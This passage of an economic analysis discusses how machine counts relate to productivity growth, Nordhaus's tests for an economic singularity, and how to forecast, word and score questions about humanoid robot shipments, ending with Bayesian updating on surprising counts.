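Electricity boosted American growth most about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, according to research by economic historian Paul David that Crafts cites. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories around 1900 and about half around 1920. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, far faster than in the two decades before.

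David's explanation is that factories had to change their layout. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which changed little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Total horsepower would have been a poor indicator of this change, because one large motor can have the same power as fifty small ones. The number of motors would have been a better indicator, since the new layout needed more of them.

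Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The American figures below, which Crafts took from the economists Oliner and Sichel, cover information and communications technology (ICT), which includes computers, software and telecom equipment.

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
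|---|---|---|---|
| ICT capital's share of income | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| ICT's contribution to productivity growth | 0.68 points | 0.87 points | 1.79 points |
| All labour productivity growth | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |

ICT already provided half of all productivity growth in the years before and after Solow's remark, but this was easy to overlook because total growth was small. Its contribution then rose by 0.92 points in the late 1990s, enough to account for the entire acceleration in productivity growth. These figures make ICT's contribution look slightly larger because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points. Without it, ICT's contribution before 1990 would still exceed steam's at its peak. In an earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts suggested that the real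 puzzle was why people had expected so much of computers so soon.

The acceleration came about 25 years after Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971. The delay thus seems to have shrunk from at least 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and 25 for computers, but this depends on the starting date. Counting from the early 1950s, when businesses bought their first computers, gives a delay of more than 40 years.

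### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that look at what capital earns and costs instead of how many machines there are. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computing and AI could push economic growth above 20% a year, which he calls a singularity. In his model the answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become cheaper. If W is the wage and P the price of using a machine, machines per worker change in proportion to

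(W / P)^σ

and the ratio of machines' income to workers' income changes in proportion to

(W / P)^(σ − 1)

Suppose machines earn 20% of a firm's income and workers 80%, and machines then become three times cheaper relative to wages.

| σ | Machines per worker | Machines' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.3 times as many | falls to 16% |
| 1 | 3 times as many | stays at 20% |
| 1.25 | 3.9 times as many | rises to 25% |

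A machine count would more than double in every row, but growth can keep accelerating only if σ is above 1. In that case, machines take over more and more of production, including the production of machines, and scarce labour limits growth less and less. If σ is below 1, labour still limits growth and workers' share of income rises, however many machines firms buy. In Nordhaus's simulation of an economy with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth exploded after about 70 years.

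He applied six tests to American data that ran to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is a monthly update that keeps three of them and adds other indicators.

| Sign of accelerating growth | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ is above 1 | unclear, since σ is close to 1 | not included, hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | no | neutral |
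| Capital's share of income rises | yes | strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | no | not included, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | yes | mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth missing from official statistics rises | no | not included, no regular data |

Even the positive results implied a distant date. Growth in Nordhaus's simulation passed 20% a year when capital earned 80% of income. American capital earned about 40% in 2015, and its share had been rising by 0.47 points a year, so it would take

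(80 − 40) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 85 years

to get there, until about 2100. This projection assumes that the share keeps rising at a constant rate, so it can't rule out the acceleration that the tests are meant to detect.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as some evidence against an early singularity but doubted Nordhaus's assumption that physical capital would keep growing slowly. The main reason to doubt this assumption is that robots might build more robots, as in the AI 2027 scenario.

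One relevant indicator is the Stanford lab's estimate of how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital, counting the whole supply chain. If the share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without paid labour. It is currently flat or falling slightly. Robot production could reach millions a year without raising this share, as long as people still mined the metals and made most of the parts.

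The lab rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive evidence overall. The strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. An indicator that only continues an old upward trend can therefore earn a high rating. Both indicators with strong ratings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were rising long before the current wave of AI.

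### What the 2026 evidence adds

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has made a bolder claim than the lab's tracker supports. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as AI entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, firms first spend time and money on training and new processes, which lowers measured productivity, and the benefits come later. But in July 2026 the lab found no break in labour productivity growth from recent levels. Growth can double from a weak year and still be within its normal range, so testing the claim will take several more years of data.

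In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning about shares and prices to AI alone. They propose tracking the income that AI capital earns and the price of using it, adjusted for quality. Their preliminary price index is falling fast enough to suggest that AI will spread widely. Their estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are less encouraging, and are consistent with an economy that hasn't yet invested enough in reorganising work. They also warn that a few AI developers dominate the totals, and that official statistics often treat a cloud subscription as a running cost, so some of the AI capital that ordinary firms use isn't counted as capital.

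Investment can show what companies expect from AI before any gains appear in productivity. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, June 2026) calculates that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This figure reflects what investors believe, so the same spending in a bubble would produce the same figure.

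### When a count tracks transformation

Past machine counts tracked economic change when two conditions held: the machine was the scarce input, and firms had reorganised around it.

An input is scarce if one more unit of it lets the firm produce more. Suppose a car plant can weld 60 cars an hour but paint only 50. Ten more welding robots would raise the robot count but not output. If the plant could weld only 40, the same robots could raise output to 50. Steam engines before 1830 were rarely scarce in this sense, because a mill owner who needed power could often build a water wheel instead. Bontadini and colleagues similarly argue that AI may add little to output if it spreads mainly through tasks that were not limiting production.

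To check for scarcity, an analyst can find the slowest step in production and see whether output rose after the machines arrived there. Signs of reorganisation include new layouts, different jobs, and integration spending that is high relative to the price of the machines. Both checks require data from factories.

Humanoids are an awkward case because one of their selling points is that they fit workstations built for people, so a factory doesn't have to reorganise. If that works, humanoids might avoid the decades that factories took to adapt to electric motors. But a humanoid at an unchanged workstation resembles the large electric motor that replaced a steam engine and drove the same shafts. At 30–50% of a person's productivity, it might turn that workstation into a bottleneck.

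## How to forecast robot counts and score the forecasts

Analysts who write down a forecast before a robot count is published can tell whether the count is higher or lower than they expected. A 2026 count of 60,000 humanoids, for example, would be high for someone who expected 30,000 but low for someone who expected 90,000. The forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold publish forecasts for robots. Metaculus users give probabilities or ranges, which the site combines into one forecast. Manifold users bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Both sites settle questions using resolution criteria fixed in advance.

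### What the questions ask

Metaculus and Epoch AI started a series of robotics questions in 2026. The table lists ten of them, with the forecasts Metaculus displayed in mid-October.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 | capability |
| When will they build a personal computer? | February 2030 | 23 | capability |
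| When will general-purpose robots build a small house? | August 2032 | 16 | capability |
| Will an army deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 | deployment |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground vehicles without crews in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 | deployment |
| What is the most drone deliveries in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 | deployment |
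| How many criteria for wide use in American homes will robots meet before 2033? | 3.71 | 18 | deployment |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 | supply of parts |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 | investment |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value of $100 billion before 2032? | 5.26 | 15 | investors' expectations |

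The questions about furniture, computers and houses concern what robots can do, regardless of how many are sold. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) also judged robots on concrete tasks, because a robot that succeeds in a demonstration may fail in ordinary use. The questions about reducers and investment concern the limits on production that Rivière and Denain later studied. Someone who expects robots to sell on hype alone should forecast high production but late dates for the tasks, while someone who expects real progress should forecast high production and early dates.

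Some forecasts come from very few people, so small changes in them mean little. The forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* was August 2030 in June and had moved six months earlier by October. The forecast probability of a million ground vehicles fell from 30% in August to 25% while the number of forecasters rose from 22 to 40. The new forecasters could have caused that fall without any news from the war.

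A forecaster can check the ground vehicle forecast with simple arithmetic. Metaculus' *Will 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles be deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces* lists 15,000 vehicles for Ukraine in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. If the number keeps doubling every year, Ukraine will deploy 480,000 in 2030, and if Russia deploys as many, the total will be 960,000. If the criteria add the armies together, the count will therefore be higher by about as much as another year of growth would add.

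Older questions are about robots in the home. In October 2025, the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot on Metaculus (2024) was August 2032, and the middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038. That implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030. Two months later, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 49%. The two questions have different criteria, so disagreement about AI doesn't explain the whole gap.

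Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot ...* is a question about whether a robot that can learn new tasks from videos will sell for less than $20,000. The forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the answer depends mostly on what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning from video. Forecasters list both research progress and uncertainty about the resolution criteria as reasons to expect a Yes. The 74% may therefore partly reflect an expectation that the criteria will be applied leniently.

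Forecasts for humanoids in the home have been very high. In October 2025, the median forecast from 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million sold for housework by the end of 2030. Bank of America expects annual humanoid shipments for all purposes to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At a constant growth rate, that would total about 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 through 2030, about a million fewer than the Metaculus forecast for housework alone.

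### Manifold's thresholds

Manifold has a series of markets on how many humanoid robots will be manufactured by a given date. The probabilities below come from Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* as of June 2025.

| Humanoids made before 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 77% |
| 100,000 | 74% |
| 200,000 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 43% |
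| 1 million | 20% |

The probability should never rise with the threshold, since anyone who has made 10,000 robots has also made 5,000. But the probability was higher for 10,000 than for 5,000, which can happen when few people trade. The market for 100,000 had only 16 traders.

Together the markets imply a median of about 380,000 humanoids by the end of 2027, interpolated between 200,000 and 500,000. Doubling every six months from 16,000 in 2025 would bring the total to about 340,000, including the roughly 2,000 made in 2024. The traders therefore expected slightly faster growth than this trend, which Denain and Rivière distrusted.

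However, they expected very little growth in the following years. The probability of 100,000 humanoids rose only from 74% before 2028 to 81% before 2031. These odds imply that if makers hadn't reached 100,000 by the end of 2027, they had about a one-in-four chance of doing so in the next three years. That makes little sense for a fast-growing product. More likely, the remaining doubt was about whether anyone could verify the number, or traders didn't want to tie up play money for years.

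Robot counts are difficult to verify because the markets use an unusually strict definition. A robot must walk on two legs, have hands that can grip, stand 1.25–3 metres tall, weigh 25–500 kilograms, and run for an hour on its own power. It must also lift a 5-kilogram box off the floor and carry it 10 metres. No research firm publishes a count of robots that meet this definition. A commenter on Manifold's *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* expected getting production data to be the main difficulty, because most makers are not listed companies.

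The probability of 10,000 humanoids was still 88% in December 2025, when ordinary counts for the year already ranged from 7,000 to 20,000. By September 2026, fewer than one in five of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research had counted since the start of 2025 would have had to qualify for the total to reach 10,000. A trader on Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* pointed out that Unitree launched its G1 robot at $16,000 without hands. That version fails the definition, although most shipment totals count it as a full unit. The market's probability was 76% in December 2025.

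Manifold's *Over one hundred thousand humanoid robots will be deployed* makes the supposed link to AI explicit. It takes its wording from an article that argued the AI boom had so far happened almost entirely in software and would next transform the physical world. But deployments can pass 100,000 without that transformation if theme parks and shops buy most of the robots, as they did in the third quarter of 2026.

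In the Asterisk discussion, one participant argues that if AI were good enough to operate existing robot bodies, annual humanoid production would help show how many bodies it had. He is using production to measure the supply of bodies, not AI progress. Another participant doubts that current humanoids can handle objects well enough to serve as those bodies.

### Driverless vehicles as a test of AI

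Forecasters have also used driverless vehicles to judge AI more broadly. *Long list of AI questions* includes cars that drive as well as people in all circumstances "as a test case", on the reasoning that if developers can't build such a car by a certain year, they probably can't build an AI agent able to destroy the world by then either. This inference is weak because driving needs quick and reliable physical control, while a dangerous agent might work entirely on computers.

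Another series included a question about how many American states would have driverless Waymo rides (christian, 2024, *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series With Timothy B. Lee*). A count of states is easy to check, but it depends on state law and Waymo's choice of markets as well as how well the cars drive.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* asked whether the military would admit, within the next four quarters, that an autonomously operated drone had used lethal force against a person. Secret use wouldn't count, so forecasters also had to predict disclosure. The four-quarter window moved forward every quarter, so a forecast made in November covered the following calendar year, while one made in January covered the year from April. An analyst therefore can't read a series of these forecasts as changing opinions about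 one event. An administrator has since voided the question.

### How to word a question about humanoid shipments

The question "How many humanoids will ship in 2026?" has several correct answers, depending on whose count is used. Counterpoint's count is on course to reach about 54,000. The table estimates what other organisations would report for the same year, assuming the ratio of each one's count to Counterpoint's stays the same.

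| Source named in the question | Its latest count | Counterpoint's count for that period | Estimated total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7,000 in 2025 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Omdia | 13,317 in 2025 | 16,000 | 45,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 in the first half of 2026 | 22,000 | 47,000 |
| Counterpoint | 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 | 38,000 | 54,000 |
| IDC | 25,000 in the first half of 2026 | 22,000 | 61,000 |

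A question about whether more than 50,000 humanoids will ship would resolve as Yes with Counterpoint or IDC as the source, and as No with any of the others.

Publications can give different figures from the same firm. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production at more than 20,000 in 2025, but Power Transmission Engineering's *Interact Analysis examines market outlook for gearboxes and geared motors* attributes a figure of over 10,000 to the firm for the same year. "Over 10,000" could include 20,000, but the growth from just under 2,000 was tenfold in one account and about fivefold in the other. A forecast question that names only the firm could therefore resolve either way, so it has to name the publication or specify that the earliest figure counts.

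Including or excluding consumer sales can change a count as much as the choice of source. If private buyers took a fifth of 60,000 humanoids, a count that excluded these sales, as IFR's does, would be 48,000. A few questions instead count only consumer robots. Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* counts only humanoids that households can buy at an advertised price and that do at least five household tasks "out of the box". This tests capability better, but someone has to test every model before the question can resolve.

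The wording below avoids most of these problems:

> **How many humanoid robots will Counterpoint Research report as shipped worldwide in 2026?** The question resolves to the first full-year figure that Counterpoint publishes between 1 January and 30 June 2027, regardless of later revisions. All robots that Counterpoint classes as humanoids count, including those on wheels and those sold to consumers. If Counterpoint reports "installations" instead of shipments, that figure counts. If it publishes only quarterly figures, their sum counts. "More than 50,000" resolves as 50,000, and a range resolves as its midpoint. If Counterpoint publishes none of these figures by 30 June 2027, the question resolves to IDC's first full-year figure published by that date. If IDC has not published one either, the question is void.

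The rule on installations is needed because Counterpoint used "installations" for its 2025 total and "shipments" for 2026. Asking for a number is also better than asking whether shipments will pass 50,000, because it lets forecasters give a range and earn credit for being close.

This wording makes the question easy to resolve from Counterpoint's count, but the answer would be a poor measure of AI progress. Forecasters could also ask how many humanoids have worked at least 1,000 hours for customers that have ordered again, with a limit on human interventions per hour. That question would be harder to resolve because customers rarely publish such data, but the answer would be a much better measure of what the robots can do.

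### How past forecasts turned out

For quantities that grow quickly, it helps to measure a forecast's error in doublings:

error = log₂(forecast ÷ outcome)

A forecast of twice the true number has an error of +1 doubling, and a forecast of half the true number has an error of −1. For humanoids, an error of one doubling equals about seven months of growth at the recent rate.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error in doublings |
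|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, industrial installations in 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | −0.07 |
| Tesla, Optimus production in 2025 | 5,000 | 150 delivered | +5.1 |
| Manifold trader, humanoids made per year until the end of the decade | under 2,500 | about 16,000 in 2025 | at least −2.7 |
| Morgan Stanley, humanoid sales in 2026, earlier forecast | 14,000 | about 54,000 expected | −1.9 |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast of January 2026 | 28,000 | about 54,000 expected | −0.9 |

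IFR's forecast was 5% too low. The industrial market changes slowly, so even a forecast of no change from 2024 would have been only 10% too low. IFR predicted that installations would rise by 33,000 and they rose by 61,000, so it predicted about half of the growth.

An analyst can also score a forecast wrongly by taking the outcome from a different organization's count. ABI Research's *Chinese Industrial Robot Makers Challenge Giants as Market Rockets to 649,000 Units by 2030* (2025) forecasts growth from about 400,000 shipments in 2024 to 649,000 in 2030. IFR counted 542,000 installations in 2024. Scaled by the ratio of the two 2024 counts, ABI's forecast corresponds to about 880,000 installations, so IFR's figure of 603,000 for 2025 doesn't put the forecast nearly five years ahead of schedule.

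Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. All About Industries' *Humanoid robots the first steps in the factory* cites Omdia's figure of 150 deliveries in 2025, which would make Tesla's forecast for that year too high by a factor of 33. The error could be smaller, because robots that Tesla built and kept may not appear in a delivery count. The 2026 target is also out of reach, because Tesla had only made its first production models in Fremont by October. In May 2025, Musk said he wanted to make a million robots within five years.

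Metaculus users were more sceptical. Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* requires a thousand identical robots before 2028 and also has a rule about autonomy. In June 2025, the site gave this a 10% chance, even though Tesla planned to build five times as many that year. Individual users had given probabilities of 99.9% and 1% in 2024. The Brier score is the usual way to grade such forecasts:

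(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and a lower score is better. If Tesla succeeds, the user who gave 1% will score 0.98 and the one who gave 99.9% will score almost 0. If it fails, the first user will score almost 0 and the second almost 1. Neither can learn much from one question, so a track record needs many questions.

Pessimists have also been badly wrong about humanoids. The Manifold trader who expected fewer than 2,500 a year thought businesses would spend a year or two trying a few units before buying more. He may have been right about factories, but he overlooked laboratories, schools and entertainers. *State of AI*, a yearly report, wrongly predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, which says the prediction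 was right about the product but wrong about the capital.

Morgan Stanley's forecast was also too low, even after the bank doubled it. All About Industries describes the forecast as global, but it may cover only China. If so, it was still too low, because China's share of IDC's count for the first half of 2026 was already more than 19,000.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the longest public track records on robots. He published predictions with dates in January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. Many of them give an earliest year. For example, he expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030. In his January 2026 scorecard, he adds new predictions about humanoids and self-driving cars and discusses what he nearly got wrong and what he missed in 2018.

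A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the technology arrives early, so a sceptic can be right many times just because most ambitious products are late. Brooks's dates would be easier to compare with other forecasts if each came with a probability. His predictions are still clearly better evidence about AI than shipment forecasts, because the general availability of dexterous hands is a capability, and shipping more robots that can dance but lack such hands would not count towards it.

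### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

Forecasts for humanoid shipments in 2026 range from 50,000 to 90,000. The table compares them with shipments doubling every six months from the 16,000 of 2025. The last column gives the number that makers would have to ship in the fourth quarter, by Counterpoint's count.

| Forecaster | Humanoids in 2026 | Implied doubling time | Needed in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
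| Counterpoint | over 50,000 | 7.3 months | 12,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 60,000 | 6.3 months | 22,000 |
| Six-month doubling | 64,000 | 6 months | 26,000 |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 4.8 months | 52,000 |

Makers shipped about 16,000 robots in the third quarter. Counterpoint's forecast is therefore very likely to come true, while Bank of America's would come true only if shipments more than tripled in three months, or if the bank counts many robots that Counterpoint leaves out. The six-month benchmark would be 28,000 robots based on IFR's count for 2025, or 80,000 based on Interact Analysis's higher count.

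Forecasts for 2030 differ more. The growth rates below assume a total of 54,000 in 2026.

| Reported by | Humanoids shipped in 2030 | Growth per year from 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives & Controls | over 250,000 | 47% | 22 months |
| IDC | over 750,000 | 93% | 13 months |
| Fortune, from Bank of America | 1.2 million | 117% | 11 months |

The lowest figure is the base case of a group of researchers, reported by Drives & Controls, who expect industry to buy almost all humanoids in 2030. All three forecasts assume that growth will slow sharply from its current rate. Even the highest is below the 1.5–3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030 after a breakthrough, so none of the forecasts requires one.

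Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 13 million humanoids in service by 2035 and a billion by 2050, in a market worth $5 trillion, and that Citigroup expects a $7 trillion market. Nobody can score the 2050 forecast for decades, but an analyst can test the assumptions behind long-term forecasts now. For example, Citigroup expects humanoids in industry to pay for themselves in as little as 36 weeks. At UBTech's average price of $109,000, a robot would have to save about $157,000 a year to do so. At the $29,600 average in IDC's data, it would have to save about $43,000 a year, which is roughly a full-time wage in a rich country and much more than a robot working one shift a day at half of human speed would save.

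The same check is useful for starting figures. MarketsandMarkets, a market research firm, puts the humanoid market at $2.92 billion in 2025. Even if makers sold 20,000 humanoids that year, the average price would be $146,000, several times IDC's average. The figure probably includes more than the robots or uses very different data.

Banks and vendors have reasons to forecast growth. Banks earn fees when robot companies sell shares, and their research helps attract investors. *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, from the American investment bank William Blair, promotes a report called *Race to Infinite Labor* to readers who want to profit from "multi-trillion-dollar opportunities". It also gives investors the good advice to watch failure rates and task completion. Vendors raise money on their production targets, and those targets influence other forecasts. For example, a Manifold trader bet on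 100,000 humanoids before 2028 after reading that Figure planned to ship that many.

These interests don't always lead to forecasts that are too high, as Morgan Stanley's figures for 2026 show. A forecaster's past errors are a better basis for correcting a new forecast than the forecaster's motives, though few forecasters of humanoid robots have much of a record yet.

### How far a surprising count should move a belief

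Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a count should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the count if robots had become more capable, divided by its probability if they had not.

Suppose an analyst wants to know in January 2030 whether robots became able to do most manual work at the start of 2028. Before seeing the count for 2029, she thinks there is a 10% chance that they did, or odds of 1 to 9. She expects a count of about 800,000 humanoids in 2029 without the advance and 1.6 million with it, close to the estimates in the earlier example of a breakthrough in 2028. The count turns out to be 1.6 million.

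It would be a mistake to conclude that the advance probably happened because the count matches that forecast. The answer depends on how often production would have reached 1.6 million anyway. If her errors in doublings follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the likelihood ratio is

e^((a² − b²) ÷ 2s²)

Here a is how many doublings separate the count from the forecast without the advance, and b is how many separate it from the forecast with the advance. In this case a is 1 and b is 0.

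| s | About two-thirds of outcomes fall within | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a factor of 1.4 of the forecast | 7.4 | 45% |
| 1 | a factor of 2 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 2 | a factor of 4 | 1.13 | 11% |

A count twice as high as expected should raise a forecaster's belief from 10% to 45% if she can forecast production precisely, but only to 15% if she is often wrong by a factor of two. For humanoids, a typical error below one doubling (s < 1) is hard to justify because published counts for 2025 differ by 1.5 doublings and forecasts for 2030 differ by more than two.

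The calculation changes if she learns only that the count passed 1.6 million, as she would from a Manifold market. With s at 1, the chance of passing that number is 50% with the advance and 16% without it. The ratio is about 3, so her belief rises to 26%. This is more than if she had learned that the count was exactly 1.6 million, because "at least 1.6 million" includes much higher counts, which would be stronger evidence.

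She should also consider other causes of high production. Suppose there was a 20% chance that subsidies or speculation would double production without any advance. Even with s at 0.5, the likelihood ratio would fall from 7.4 to 3.2, and the new probability would fall from 45% to 26%. This matters a great deal for humanoids, since most buyers so far have wanted them for research, display or entertainment.

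A direct test could give her much stronger evidence. Suppose several factories let robots work on unfamiliar tasks for a month, and the robots match human output without help. If this result had a 60% chance with the advance and a 6% chance without it, the likelihood ratio would be 10. The result alone would raise her belief from 10% to 53%. Together with the count, it would raise her belief to 65% if s is 1. She can multiply the two ratios because the factory results don't depend on the shipment data. Three bank reports citing the same count would still give her only one ratio.
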